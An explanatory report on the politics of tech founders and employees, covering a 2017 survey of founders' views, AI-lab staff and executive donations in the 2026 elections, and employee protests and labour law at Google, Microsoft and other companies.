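The researchers drew a random sample of 8,499 people from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. They tested questions on small groups from the sample, registered their predictions, and then sent the final survey to 4,245 people they had not yet contacted. Of the 691 who replied (16 per cent), the researchers excluded 88 who were neither citizens nor residents of the United States. Most of the rest were millionaires, and a typical respondent ran a company with about 100 employees. People whose companies had closed were less likely to reply. The results therefore describe successful founders in general, very few of whom are famous or have billions to spend on elections.

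In the same week, the researchers put the same questions to 1,152 donors to the two main parties and 1,636 members of the public. They did not survey tech employees.

Three-quarters of the founders had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, and 8.8 per cent Trump. On social issues they were as liberal as Democratic donors: 96 per cent supported same-sex marriage and 82 per cent favoured gun control. They also supported redistribution, which is harder to reconcile with the Californian ideology. Some 83 per cent would raise taxes on people earning over $1 million a year, 76 per cent on those earning over $250,000, and 82 per cent wanted universal health care even if it meant higher taxes. Only 6 per cent wanted the federal government to spend less on the poor.

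On regulation, the founders were more conservative than ordinary Republicans and close to Republican donors. Seventy per cent opposed regulating Uber as strictly as taxis. They were most conservative about employment. Eighty-two per cent thought it was too difficult to fire workers and wanted the government to make it easier, whereas most Democrats wanted to make it harder. Seventy-four per cent of founders wanted labour unions to have less influence, compared with 33 per cent of Democrats in the public and 18 per cent of Democratic donors.

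Broockman and colleagues also asked everyone to choose between four combinations of policies. "Redistribute" here means taxing the wealthy to fund social programmes.

| Preferred combination | Founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Democrats in the public | Republicans in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate tightly and redistribute | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% | 53.8% | 28.8% |
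| Regulate lightly and redistribute | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% | 36.3% | 34.5% |
| Regulate tightly, don't redistribute | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 6.0% | 9.3% |
| Regulate lightly, don't redistribute | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% | 3.9% | 27.4% |

### Libertarian or "liberaltarian"

Broockman and colleagues rejected the label "libertarian" for these founders, mainly because of their views on tax and welfare. They also asked whether people would like to live in a society where the government provided only defence and policing, so that everyone was free to earn as much as they could. Among founders, 23.5 per cent agreed, compared with 43.8 per cent of Democrats in the public and 68.4 per cent of Republican donors.

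That answer is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 5.1 per cent of Democratic donors agreed, and they are probably the fairest comparison, since most of them are also well off and vote as most founders do. The statement is also extreme, so someone could reject it because they want public health insurance and still think that markets should set wages and prices and that employers should hire and fire as they like. Most of the founders seem to have thought something like this, which makes them fairly libertarian about how companies operate but much less so about what happens to the profits.

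The word "liberaltarian" describes this mixture. Interviewed for *The Rise of the 'Liberaltarian'* (Gelfand, 2020), Malhotra summed up the founders' approach as letting markets operate and redistributing income afterwards. The usual Democratic approach also tries to make incomes more equal before tax, through unions and employment law. Broockman expected this difference to cause conflict inside the party over issues such as whether Uber drivers should count as employees.

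Sceptics reply that founders were liberal only where it cost them little. When *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* (Malhotra 2023) presented the findings again on the blog Crooked Timber, one reader answered that these people were at best libertarians willing to pay their taxes. Taken literally, the objection fails, because higher taxes on incomes over $1 million would cost many founders a good deal. But the tax questions were about annual income, while much of a founder's wealth is in shares, and supporting a tax in a survey costs nothing. The objection is stronger if it covers control as well as money. A founder who pays more tax still decides who works at the company and what it makes, whereas a union or a dismissal law would limit those decisions. The founders supported higher taxes but were protective of their authority, which fits the Californian ideology's claim that founders and owners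 should decide what is built.

Broockman and colleagues tested whether founders were simply defending their own industry. They asked a random half of each group whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand is high, and asked the other half about florists who raise prices on holidays. Among founders, 93 per cent thought Uber's pricing was fair and 96 per cent thought the florists' was. Most Democrats and most Republicans in the public thought the florists were being unfair. Nearly as many founders wanted to weaken public-sector unions (72 per cent) as private-sector ones (76 per cent), although tech companies never have to bargain with public-sector unions. Self-interest may still have played a part, as Broockman told Gelfand, but the founders do seem to have believed in free markets on principle.

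The most useful evidence for comparing founders with staff is a follow-up survey of Stanford undergraduates in March 2018. Among computer science students, 57 per cent chose light regulation with redistribution, almost the same share as among founders, compared with 39 per cent of biology students. The computer scientists also agreed with founders that Uber and the florists were pricing fairly, but on unions they answered much like other Democrats. Perhaps founders come to dislike unions by running companies, or perhaps the students who already dislike unions go on to found companies. Either way, someone can start a career in tech with a founder's faith in markets and no particular objection to unions. Stanford students are an unusual group, though, and many had probably given unions little thought.

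### The move towards Trump

By November 2023, Malhotra suspected that the founders' views had changed, though he acknowledged that he had no survey evidence. Tech leaders had spoken out against Covid lockdowns and vaccine mandates, some had resisted the emphasis on racial equity that followed George Floyd's murder in 2020, and many disliked the left's support for limits on speech. The Biden administration had also sued Google under antitrust law. Others think that staff protests pushed executives to the right.

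Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, endorsed Trump in July 2024. Elon Musk had spent more than $250 million on Trump and other Republicans by the end of the campaign, according to federal filings. In 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna joined the largest donors, giving $50 million to two political networks, according to Mission Local. Half went to MAGA Inc., which supports Trump, and half to Leading the Future, which backs candidates from both parties who favour light regulation of AI.

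Other gifts, such as those to an inauguration fund, are weaker evidence of what the donors believe, because a company that needs permits, contracts or goodwill from the government has reason to be polite to whoever has just won. After the 2024 election Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a longtime Democratic donor, gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. Yet Gizmodo reported that his largest political contributions in 2025 were $7,000 to a fund for the Democratic senator Mark Warner and $6,600 to the Democratic Party of Virginia. Only a handful of OpenAI's executives gave anything that year, and most of them gave a few thousand dollars to candidates from both parties.

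Other executives moved in the same direction as Musk, Andreessen, Horowitz, Altman and the Brockmans, but even a much longer list would be short compared with the number of founders who already supported Trump in 2016. If the respondents to the 2017 survey were typical, roughly 650 of the US-based founders and chief executives in the original Crunchbase sample had backed him that year. The donations show that more of the industry's political money went to Republicans, but not whether the average founder's politics changed. Finding that out would require repeating the 2017 survey.

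### Defence contracts and government support

Tech executives who supported Trump often also wanted to sell to the armed forces and wanted the government to help American AI companies. Some of this is compatible with libertarianism, though it looks like a departure from it. Even the minimal government described in the 2017 survey provides national defence, which requires buying equipment. The founders in that survey also preferred private companies to government agencies for running publicly funded social programmes, and under a defence contract the state similarly pays a private firm to do the work.

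Subsidies and other special help are harder to justify on libertarian grounds, because the state is then choosing which industry or company should succeed. Leading the Future is a borderline case. When it launched in August 2025 with $100 million, Fortune (2025) described it as sharing the pro-industry position of David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. The group denies opposing all regulation and says it supports federal rules that do not stifle innovation. A libertarian could back it in the hope that federal rules would be lighter than state ones, and an executive with no political philosophy could back it in the hope of lower costs.

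"Pro-business" probably describes these executives better than "libertarian". The two positions overlap on whether to regulate a company but differ when the company wants something from the state. Barbrook and Cameron pointed out that government money is not new to Silicon Valley. Some staff object to military work for their own reasons. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, publicly resigned in July 2026 over the company's AI contract with the Pentagon.

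### The 2026 election at OpenAI

Selling had already compared eighteen sectors and found a large political gap between tech's leaders and its employees. In the 2026 election, leaders and staff at the frontier AI laboratories donated in the same races, which made it possible to examine the gap within individual companies.

Much of the money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The Brockmans each gave $12.5 million to one called Leading the Future. Andreessen Horowitz gave it $50 million, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law that imposes safety and reporting requirements on the largest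 AI developers. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that Leading the Future's network spent about $8.2 million against him.

Some of Brockman's staff donated to the other side. Seven current OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded partly to counter Leading the Future. Sixteen gave a total of $86,000 directly to Bores, and 17 gave $93,000 to Scott Wiener, the California state senator whose own AI safety bill OpenAI's leaders had opposed. None of the employees in Mission Local's analysis gave to Brockman's side.

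Most of the staff money came from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who has worked on reducing AI's harms to society. He gave $200,000 to Guardrails Alliance and $200,000 to Dream NYC, a super PAC supporting Bores. Including his gifts to candidates, he gave at least $428,000. He told *Wired* that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that held private companies accountable.

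OpenAI's leaders did not all side with Brockman either. Altman gave $7,000 to Senator Warner, who later introduced a bill to regulate AI, and OpenAI staff gave Warner another $18,000.

### Anthropic and DeepMind

Anthropic's chief executive and staff donors were on the same side. In May 2026 Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, a super PAC that supports candidates from both parties who favour AI safety rules. Five of his employees gave it a combined $2.2 million. Another employee, machine learning researcher Daniel Ziegler, gave $790,000 to Dream NYC. According to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), Public First raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter and passed $3.3 million of it to an affiliate that backs Democrats. The affiliate spent heavily on Bores.

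Google DeepMind's staff gave at least $320,000 to federal races, including $250,000 that Kate Woolverton, a software engineer, gave to Public First.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's largest gift on AI policy | Greg and Anna Brockman: $25 million to Leading the Future | Dario Amodei: $1 million to Public First | None reported |
| Staff gifts to super PACs that favour regulation | 7 people: over $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance; 1 person: $200,000 to Dream NYC | 5 people: $2.2 million to Public First; 1 person: $790,000 to Dream NYC | 1 person: $250,000 to Public First |
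| Staff gifts to Bores's campaign | 16 people: $86,000 | 45 people: $254,000 | None reported |
| Staff gifts to Wiener's campaign | 17 people: $93,000 | 34 people: about $200,000 | 4 people: about $19,000 |

The figures come from Mission Local and Fearn, and some people appear in more than one row. Cerón Uribe gave about 70 per cent of the OpenAI staff money in the table, and six people gave nearly 90 per cent of the Anthropic staff money.

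Direct gifts to candidates are spread more widely, because the law caps them at $7,000 per candidate across the primary and general elections. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 such donations from Anthropic staff by the end of March 2026, worth more than $880,000, and 162 from OpenAI staff, worth more than $300,000. The average Anthropic donor had given over $12,500, which implies about 70 donors. The employer named in a filing can be out of date. For example, one person listed under OpenAI, with $17,500 in donations, had left for Anthropic in 2024.

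Anthropic's staff and chief executive may also agree partly because people who want regulation prefer to work there. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was careless about safety. Others followed, including Jan Leike, who later gave to Public First. Commercial interest could contribute too, though it can't explain why OpenAI's staff gave to the same candidates.

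### A narrow cause with wealthy donors

These donors are a small and unusual group of tech workers. Many of the largest donors at OpenAI appear to work on AI safety. Pay at the laboratories is often in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars and sometimes reaches millions. Transformer also connects the donations to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it will do the most good and has many members who worry about AI. Zhao Li, who studies corporate politics at New York University, told Mission Local that such employees are hard to replace and presumably have secure jobs. Contractors who rate chatbot answers for an hourly wage are easy to replace and lack job security.

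The donors support AI safety regulation, which is not the same as left-wing economics. Bores and Wiener are Democrats, but Public First has a sister committee for Republicans, and Leike gave to both its Democratic and Republican super PACs. The split at OpenAI is thus mostly a disagreement about who should control a powerful technology, with people from the left and right on both sides.

The staff donors were publicly opposing one of their company's founders, which bears on the Californian ideology. Amodei is a founder too, and his $1 million shows that not every founder now opposes regulation, as founders generally did in 2017.

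### What the money achieved

Bores lost the June primary to another Democrat, Micah Lasher, even though groups that favoured regulation had spent about $19 million to help him. In his victory speech, Lasher said he would not take his cues from either AI company. But *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) noted that Lasher then promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores, so Leading the Future defeated Bores but did not stop the policy. Wiener won his seat in November, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*.

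OpenAI's staff may have had more effect inside the company. At a meeting in May 2026, they questioned Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, about the company's links with the super PAC network Leading the Future. The network told Transformer for its article *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* that it had never received money from OpenAI. The company said Lehane had been consulted when the super PAC was starting up but was no longer involved. In June, OpenAI published a statement saying that no outside political group spoke for it.

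Ten days after that statement, Brockman told staff on Slack that he had "no plans to donate more at this time" to Leading the Future, and that he felt terrible that the super PAC had become such a distraction for people at the company. The couple had pledged it $50 million, half of it due in 2026. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits the staff with the reversal, while Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from both inside and outside OpenAI. Brockman's message supports the view that staff mattered, though he may also have been thinking of customers and the press, and he did not rule out giving again. If staff pressure was the main reason, it cost Leading the Future $25 million, about forty times what the OpenAI employees in the table gave to the other side.

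## How tech staff press their employers without a union

The OpenAI employees who objected to Greg Brockman's donations had no union and did not threaten to strike. Most tech workers who have challenged their employers since the mid-2010s were in the same position. They signed letters, questioned executives at meetings, talked to journalists and occasionally walked out. These protests can start within days, because nobody has to win a union election first. But a company that gives in can later reverse its decision, because it has signed no agreement with its staff.

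### How an internal protest works

Employees at large software companies communicate through internal mailing lists, forums and chat channels, where grievances spread easily. An employee finds out about a contract or policy and posts about it. Colleagues elsewhere in the company add what they know, and a few write a letter in a shared document, ideally with a demand specific enough for a manager to grant. As signatures accumulate, people who were nervous about signing can see that they would not be alone.

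A journalist usually gets hold of the letter eventually. Managers can then no longer treat the matter as an internal discussion, because they also have to answer customers, politicians and people they hope to hire. Staff who leak documents take a risk, since employment contracts commonly forbid sharing confidential information.

Managers then compare what they would lose by giving way with what the protest could cost them. The second amount is usually called leverage, the losses workers can impose on an employer by stopping work, leaving or speaking out. In a hypothetical case, a contract earns $5 million a year in profit, and the company loses $300,000 in recruitment and delays whenever an engineer resigns or a good candidate turns down a job. If ten engineers resign over the contract, the company loses $3 million and still does better by keeping it. If ten candidates also turn down jobs,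 the loss rises to $6 million, more than the contract's annual profit. The same protest would have little chance against a contract that earned $100 million.

Real managers can't calculate this exactly, because they have to guess how many of the people who signed would leave and whether giving way would encourage staff to object to other contracts. But such protests should work best when the contract is small and engineers can easily find other jobs, which was roughly the situation at Google in 2018.

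### Project Maven and the weapons pledge

Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme launched in 2017, used machine learning to pick out people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage. Google supplied software for it, and most of the company's staff learned of the contract only in early 2018. That April more than 3,000 of them signed a letter telling Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the contract and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. More than 4,000 employees eventually signed, and about a dozen resigned.

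Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million. Leaked emails suggested that executives had expected the work to grow to as much as $250 million a year. In June Greene announced that Google would not renew the contract, which meant giving up that potential growth as well. A week later Pichai published a set of AI principles that ruled out building, among other things, weapons and surveillance technology that violated international norms.

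This was less than the signatories had asked for. Google promised not to make weapons, but Pichai said it would keep working with the armed forces in other areas. In 2022 it became one of four companies to share a large Pentagon cloud contract. The staff had changed what Google did, but apparently had little effect on the military, which continued Maven with other suppliers.

In February 2025 Google removed the list from its principles, six years and eight months after making the pledge. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika said that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. In 2026 Google signed the AI agreement with the Pentagon that prompted further staff protests.

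Microsoft's staff tried much the same tactic in February 2019, when they asked the company to end a $480 million contract to supply the US Army with headsets based on its HoloLens. The headsets overlay computer images on the wearer's view. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that Microsoft would not withhold technology from the institutions of elected governments, and the company kept the contract. Microsoft had sold software to the armed forces for decades, so its managers probably had more business to lose than Google's did if they gave up that principle.

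### The Google walkout

The largest protest at Google was about how the company treated its own staff. In October 2018 the *New York Times* reported that Google had paid Andy Rubin, the creator of the Android phone system, $90 million when he left, even though it had found a sexual misconduct complaint against him credible. Rubin denied the allegation. On 1 November about 20,000 employees and contract staff, by the organisers' count, walked out of offices in some fifty cities.

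The organisers wanted an end to forced arbitration in cases of harassment and discrimination. Forced arbitration is a term in an employment contract that sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The process is usually confidential, so other employees may never learn that a colleague complained about the same manager. The organisers also asked for equal pay and opportunity, a public report on sexual harassment, a better way to report misconduct, and an employee representative on the board.

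A week later Pichai made arbitration optional for individual claims of sexual harassment and assault. Organisers objected that this left out discrimination, and some kept campaigning. In February 2019 Google announced that it would end forced arbitration for all its employees' disputes from 21 March. The company did not make its suppliers do the same, so many of the contract staff who had walked out gained nothing from the change. Google also did not put an employee on its board.

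Some organisers faced consequences for their part in it. In 2019 the newsletter of the Tech Workers Coalition, a network of activists in the industry, described reports that Google had demoted one organiser and told another that her role would "change dramatically". Google denied retaliating.

### What US law protects

US law can protect employees who protest, even if they have no union. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 covers "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection", which lawyers call protected concerted activity. An employer may not dismiss, demote or threaten people for it. To qualify, employees generally must act together, or one must act on behalf of others, and their aim must concern their interests as employees. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled that a Baltimore employer had broken the law under the act by firing seven machine-shop workers who had no union and had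 walked out because their workshop was bitterly cold.

The Google walkout fits this definition well, since harassment, pay and arbitration all affected the people who took part. The Maven letter is harder to fit because its signatories objected to what the armed forces might do with Google's software, which had no obvious bearing on their own pay, hours or safety. The Supreme Court accepted in 1978 that workers may campaign together on wider political questions, such as the minimum wage, but said the connection with their interests as employees can become too remote.

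Staff can sometimes tie a protest more closely to their own working conditions. If a manager moves engineers onto a weapons project against their wishes, the engineers can complain together about the assignment, and if the company punishes one of them, the others can protest against the punishment. Attacking the product alone is riskier. In a 1953 case, technicians in a contract dispute with a North Carolina television station handed out leaflets that criticised its programmes but did not mention the dispute. The Supreme Court let the station fire them for disloyalty.

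Employees who occupy an office in protest can lose their legal protection, even if their complaint is about working conditions. The National Labor Relations Act excludes supervisors and independent contractors. When the NLRB finds that a company fired someone illegally, it can order reinstatement and back pay but cannot impose a fine, and these remedies do little to deter a company worth trillions of dollars.

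Forming a union is the usual way to get more protection, but unions don't take on every group that approaches them. *Disorganized Labor Law* (Oswalt, 2025) examines workers who ask a union for help and get a refusal or no reply. Oswalt calls the legal route to a formal union "bureaucratic, confusing, slow, and scary". So some people who protest without a union may do so because they have no alternative.

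### The Tech Workers Coalition

Much of the protest at Google and Microsoft came from well-paid permanent staff. The Tech Workers Coalition has tried to connect them with cooks, cleaners and others who work in the same buildings. Matt Schaefer, a software engineer, and Rachel Melendes founded it in 2014. Melendes had worked in a tech company's cafeteria for a contractor and became an organiser for the service workers' union Unite Here. Tan and Redwine (2026) write in *The Beginnings of TWC (excerpt from Against Tech Oligarchy)* that the founders held as principles that everyone whose labour sustains the industry is a tech worker, and that even a highly paid engineer has interests opposed to management's. Tan and Redwine, both members, present the group as a direct challenge to the Californian ideology.

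One detailed account covers Facebook in 2017, when Unite Here was organising cafeteria workers employed by a contractor called Flagship Facility Services. Activists supporting the workers reasoned that Facebook had the real power over these jobs, so the workers would have a better chance if Facebook stayed neutral and did not campaign against the union. Members of the activists' coalition, including some Facebook engineers, contacted cafeteria workers the union had not yet reached and got union organisers guest passes to the main campus. They raised workers' rights at company meetings and promised to confront Facebook if Flagship retaliated. At a nearby Starbucks, they helped workers sign union cards after their shifts. About 500 workers had joined by June, and they won their union a month later.

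Unite Here's organisers led the campaign, and it might have succeeded without the engineers. But the engineers could do things a cook could not safely do, such as question executives in front of the whole company. In *Logic* magazine's interview *David Huerta, SEIU United Service Workers West*, Huerta, the leader of a union for janitors and guards, recalled similar cooperation at Google, where programmers who had stopped work invited janitors to speak.

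The coalition later opened chapters in several American cities and in Berlin and Bangalore. Thousands of people joined its Slack, a group chat where employees of the same company could find one another. Tan first met like-minded Microsoft colleagues there, because the company's own channels were too divided for political discussion. Many of the people who led protests at large companies in 2018 were members of the coalition, though it is not a union and does not bargain for anyone.

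Tan and Redwine attribute some of its growth to Bernie Sanders's 2016 presidential campaign. Google's employees gave Sanders more than any other company's did, and Microsoft, Apple and Amazon ranked third, fourth and fifth. Hillary Clinton had no tech company among her top five and only one among her top twenty. The tech companies' large, well-paid workforces should have raised their rank on her list as much as on his, so Sanders had unusually strong support at these companies before most of the protests began. His popularity with tech workers in 2020, which *Jacobin* reported, is therefore less likely to have reflected a recent move to the left.

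New members have kept joining since then. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) describes Joshua Carroll, a product manager at Google in his late thirties, who kept politics out of the office until the war in Gaza began in 2023. He joined the coalition over the Israeli government's use of Google's technology and is now a core organiser.

### The guards' strike

Security guards at tech offices went on strike in September 2026. Engineers were much less visible in the strike than they had been in Facebook's cafeterias. The guards work for contractors such as Allied Universal, Securitas and GardaWorld and, unlike most of the engineers they protect, have a union, SEIU-United Service Workers West. Stand for Security's *Silicon Valley security officers ratify first contract* (2018) announced the Silicon Valley guards' first contract, which gave many of them extra holidays and sick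 days.

The guards and contractors began talks on a new contract around April 2026. Stand for Security's *Union security officers rally in downtown San Francisco* (2026) reported that the contractors' opening offer was a 25-cent raise over four years. The guards wanted a path to $30 an hour. Median pay for guards was $20.09, compared with $28.16 for all workers in California, according to 48 Hills' *Security guards protect billion-dollar tech companies* (2026).

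On 2 September the union announced that members had authorised a strike over unfair labour practices, meaning alleged violations of labour law by the contractors. Under US law, employers can't permanently replace people who strike for that reason. The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026) reported that roughly 14,000 guards authorised it, but that is the number the union represents across California, and not all of them necessarily voted. Jones (2026), in *SF security guards for Big Tech authorize strike, demand living wage*, counted about 80 guards and union representatives at the rally.

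The dispute had already disrupted Anthropic, a frontier AI laboratory. In late August Allied Universal warned the company that guards might strike, and Anthropic told its San Francisco staff to work from home for two days. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Anthropic Tells Staff to Work From Home* that the union said it knew of no such strike. Few staff letters have had such an immediate effect on a company. But programmers can work from home, so the closure probably did Anthropic little harm.

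Thousands of guards walked out on 18 September, according to KQED's *Bay Area Security Workers Guarding Big Tech Offices Strike* (2026). Politicians, including a state assembly member and two city supervisors, spoke in their support. The union's statement on the vote mentions unnamed "allies" but quotes no engineers, and 48 Hills mentions none. Some engineers may have been in the crowd, but these accounts show no sign of an organised effort by engineers like the one at Facebook. The guards also had less need of one, since they already had a union.

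### Microsoft and the Israeli military

No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former Microsoft employees, wanted the company to end its contracts with the Israeli military and government and disclose its other ties with them. Azure is Microsoft's cloud service, which rents out storage and computing power. In April 2025 two engineers interrupted the company's fiftieth-anniversary celebrations, and in May another, Joe Lopez, interrupted a conference keynote by Satya Nadella, the chief executive. Microsoft fired Lopez. That month the company also said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

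In August the *Guardian* and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence agency, was storing a vast number of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Protesters set up a camp at Microsoft's headquarters, where police arrested 18 people on 20 August. Six days later seven people occupied the office of Brad Smith, the company's president. Microsoft dismissed several employees who had taken part in these protests.

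On 25 September Smith announced that Microsoft had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, citing its policy against providing technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The protesters had wanted much more, and Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. Smith credited the *Guardian*'s reporting, which had supplied evidence that the company said it could not obtain itself. The protests began before the report and gave Microsoft another reason to take it seriously. It is difficult to say whether the protests or the reporting mattered more, but the earlier protests had not ended any contract.

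Google's workers had protested over a similar contract, Project Nimbus, and the company fired dozens of people after sit-ins in 2024.

### Letters about immigration enforcement

Staff campaigns against Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains and deports people, go back to 2018. In *Tech Workers Must Fight the Anti-Immigrant Crackdown and Escalating Authoritarianism* (2025), the Tech Workers Coalition says that executives at the time expressed concern for immigrants and opposed the Trump administration, at least verbally. Workers at Microsoft, Amazon and elsewhere could therefore ask their employers to act on these statements by refusing to do business with ICE.

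That argument was harder to use after the 2024 election, when many executives sought better relations with Trump. Many left-leaning tech workers stopped speaking out, according to KQED's *Growing Wave of Silicon Valley Workers Condemns ICE*. Some began again after federal agents killed two people, Renée Good and Alex Pretti, in Minneapolis in January 2026. Hundreds of employees from Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and other companies signed an open letter asking their chief executives to call the White House and demand that ICE leave American cities, to cancel any contracts with the agency, and to condemn its violence publicly. In February hundreds of Google employees signed a separate letter about their own company's work for immigration agencies.

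Daniel Freedman, an Alphabet engineer and Alphabet Workers Union member, told KQED that many colleagues were afraid Google would fire them for speaking publicly. Executives were divided too, and worried about Trump's reaction. A chief executive risks fairly little by condemning a shooting, but cancelling a government contract is expensive and could provoke retaliation. Neither letter is known to have ended a contract.

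These letters also have an unusual legal status. CWA, the Alphabet Workers Union's parent union, argued that ICE had become a workplace safety concern because agents had detained some union members on the job and others felt unsafe travelling to work. By that reasoning, asking for office safety measures should be protected concerted activity. Asking Google to stop selling software to ICE is closer to the Maven letter, unless staff can show that the sales affect their own safety.

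### How the protests changed from year to year

Collective Action in Tech, an archive that Tan started in 2018, has the best-known count of publicly reported actions by workers at every level, from engineers to delivery drivers.

| Year | Actions recorded | Coverage | What stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2018 | 68 in total | Worldwide | No action explicitly against racism in 2018 |
| 2019 | 114 or 115 | Worldwide | 2 actions against racism; many more by white-collar staff than in 2020 |
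| 2020 | 119 or 124 | Worldwide | Covid safety, especially at Amazon; 19 actions against racism |
| 2021 | 69 | United States only | Discrimination; 12 new unions |

Where the table gives two figures, the first comes from Collective Action in Tech's review of 2020 and the second from a chart republished by The Wall Street Examiner. They probably differ because the archive added or reclassified some actions. The 2021 figure covers only the United States, so the fall that year looks steeper than it was. Collective Action in Tech did find a US decline, but it came from warehouse workers and other non-office staff, whose Covid protests had raised the 2020 total. Office workers organised at a higher rate than the year before. For the first time in recent years, actions at smaller companies outnumbered those at Amazon, Apple, Google, Facebook and Microsoft combined.

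Civic Tech Field Guide's *Collective Action in Tech Archive* (2022) lists the project as finished, with 506 actions, so the archive can't show what happened next. The archive also relies on public reports, so some of the growth before 2020 may have come from journalists' increased interest in the subject.

For *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025), two people searched 11,859 American newspaper articles about Google and Microsoft, from the 1980s to March 2025, and found 153 actions. Unlike the archive, this total includes individual acts such as resigning or suing. Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then declined at both companies, although the search ended before most of Microsoft's 2025 protests. Anonymous leaks and quiet internal protests such as petitions each made up 22 per cent of the total, and lawsuits 16 per cent.

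The causes were less political than the famous cases suggest. Pay, benefits and employment status accounted for 28 per cent of actions, diversity and identity for 16 per cent, and sexual harassment for 10 per cent. Protests about Palestine and war together made up 14 per cent. Not everyone in the data is on the left. Abdalla cites Kevin Cernekee, an engineer who told the press that Google had fired him for his conservative views.

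By contrast, Emily Mazo, who researches tech labour at Columbia University, says in Tech Policy Press' *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* that workers mostly organised around external issues from about 2014 to 2019. The two accounts are compatible because Abdalla's data cover nearly forty years and include individual lawsuits over pay and status. A worker can sue over unpaid benefits without opposing free markets, so a count of all actions is a poor measure of opposition to the Californian ideology.

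### Which gains lasted

Google's change to arbitration has lasted better than its weapons pledge. It cost the company little and affected no customers, so managers had less reason to reverse it. Since March 2022 a federal law has also let people with claims of sexual harassment or assault refuse arbitration, even if their contracts require it. Google could still bring back forced arbitration for other disputes. The Google walkout helped draw attention to the problem, but the wider #MeToo movement contributed at least as much to the law's passage.

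The weapons pledge had no such legal support, so the 2018 letter could not stop managers from dropping it in 2025. By then they had more reason to do so, because military interest in AI had grown and, after several years of layoffs, engineers were less sure of finding another job.

Most letters achieve less than either of these cases. Collective Action in Tech counted 31 open letters in 2020 and found little evidence that employers consistently met the demands in such letters. OnLabor's *Tech Worker Activism Presents Opportunities for Building Worker Power* describes the results of informal action as mixed. Many concessions are small. At Meta in 2026, for example, staff who objected to a data-collection programme called MCI won the right to pause it for up to 30 minutes at a time.

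Staff have sometimes changed a company's decisions, but they have not gained a permanent role in making them. The walkout's demand for an employee on Google's board would have given them one, but it was not met. It could hardly have succeeded without the consent of Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, whose shares carry extra votes that together give them a majority. The protests show that many employees disagree with the Californian ideology's claim that founders and owners should decide what is built, but Google's owners have kept that power.

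Protests may have mattered more for what employees did afterwards. Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025), in *Unlikely Organizers*, found that labour activism at a tech company was more likely six months to a year after social activism there. They argue that staff who want their work to benefit society come to trust one another by protesting together. Protesting also brings them into conflict with managers, and some then begin to organise over their own working conditions. A regression can't rule out that something else, such as unpopular management, caused both kinds of activism, but the order of events fits their explanation. MIT Technology Review's *Why the balance of power in tech is shifting toward workers* (2022) reported that in 2021, workers who might earlier have written an open letter began trying to form unions.

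## How tech unions are formed, what they have won and how well their strikes work

Since 2020, some American tech workers have sought binding contracts by winning union elections that their employers opposed, or by organising at companies that had promised to stay neutral. Others have formed minority unions, which can campaign but cannot bargain. Public employees organise under separate rules, which 2,100 technology staff at the University of California used to join a union in 2026.

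### Contested elections at Kickstarter and the New York Times

Organisers usually begin by asking colleagues privately to sign union cards, and then ask the employer to recognise the union. If it refuses, they need signatures from 30 per cent of the proposed bargaining unit to request an election from the NLRB. They prefer to have a large majority first, because some people change their minds once the employer starts campaigning. The employer can also argue that the unit includes the wrong jobs. If the union wins the election, the employer must negotiate in good faith but does not have to agree to anything.

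Kickstarter, a New York company whose website lets the public fund creative projects, was an early test for tech unions. In 2018 its managers decided to remove a project called *Always Punch Nazis* after right-wing critics complained that it encouraged violence. Employees objected and the managers reversed the decision, but this and a handful of other disputes persuaded some employees that they needed a union. Kickstarter refused to recognise the union. In September 2019 the company dismissed two organisers, including Clarissa Redwine, who later co-wrote *Against Tech Oligarchy*.

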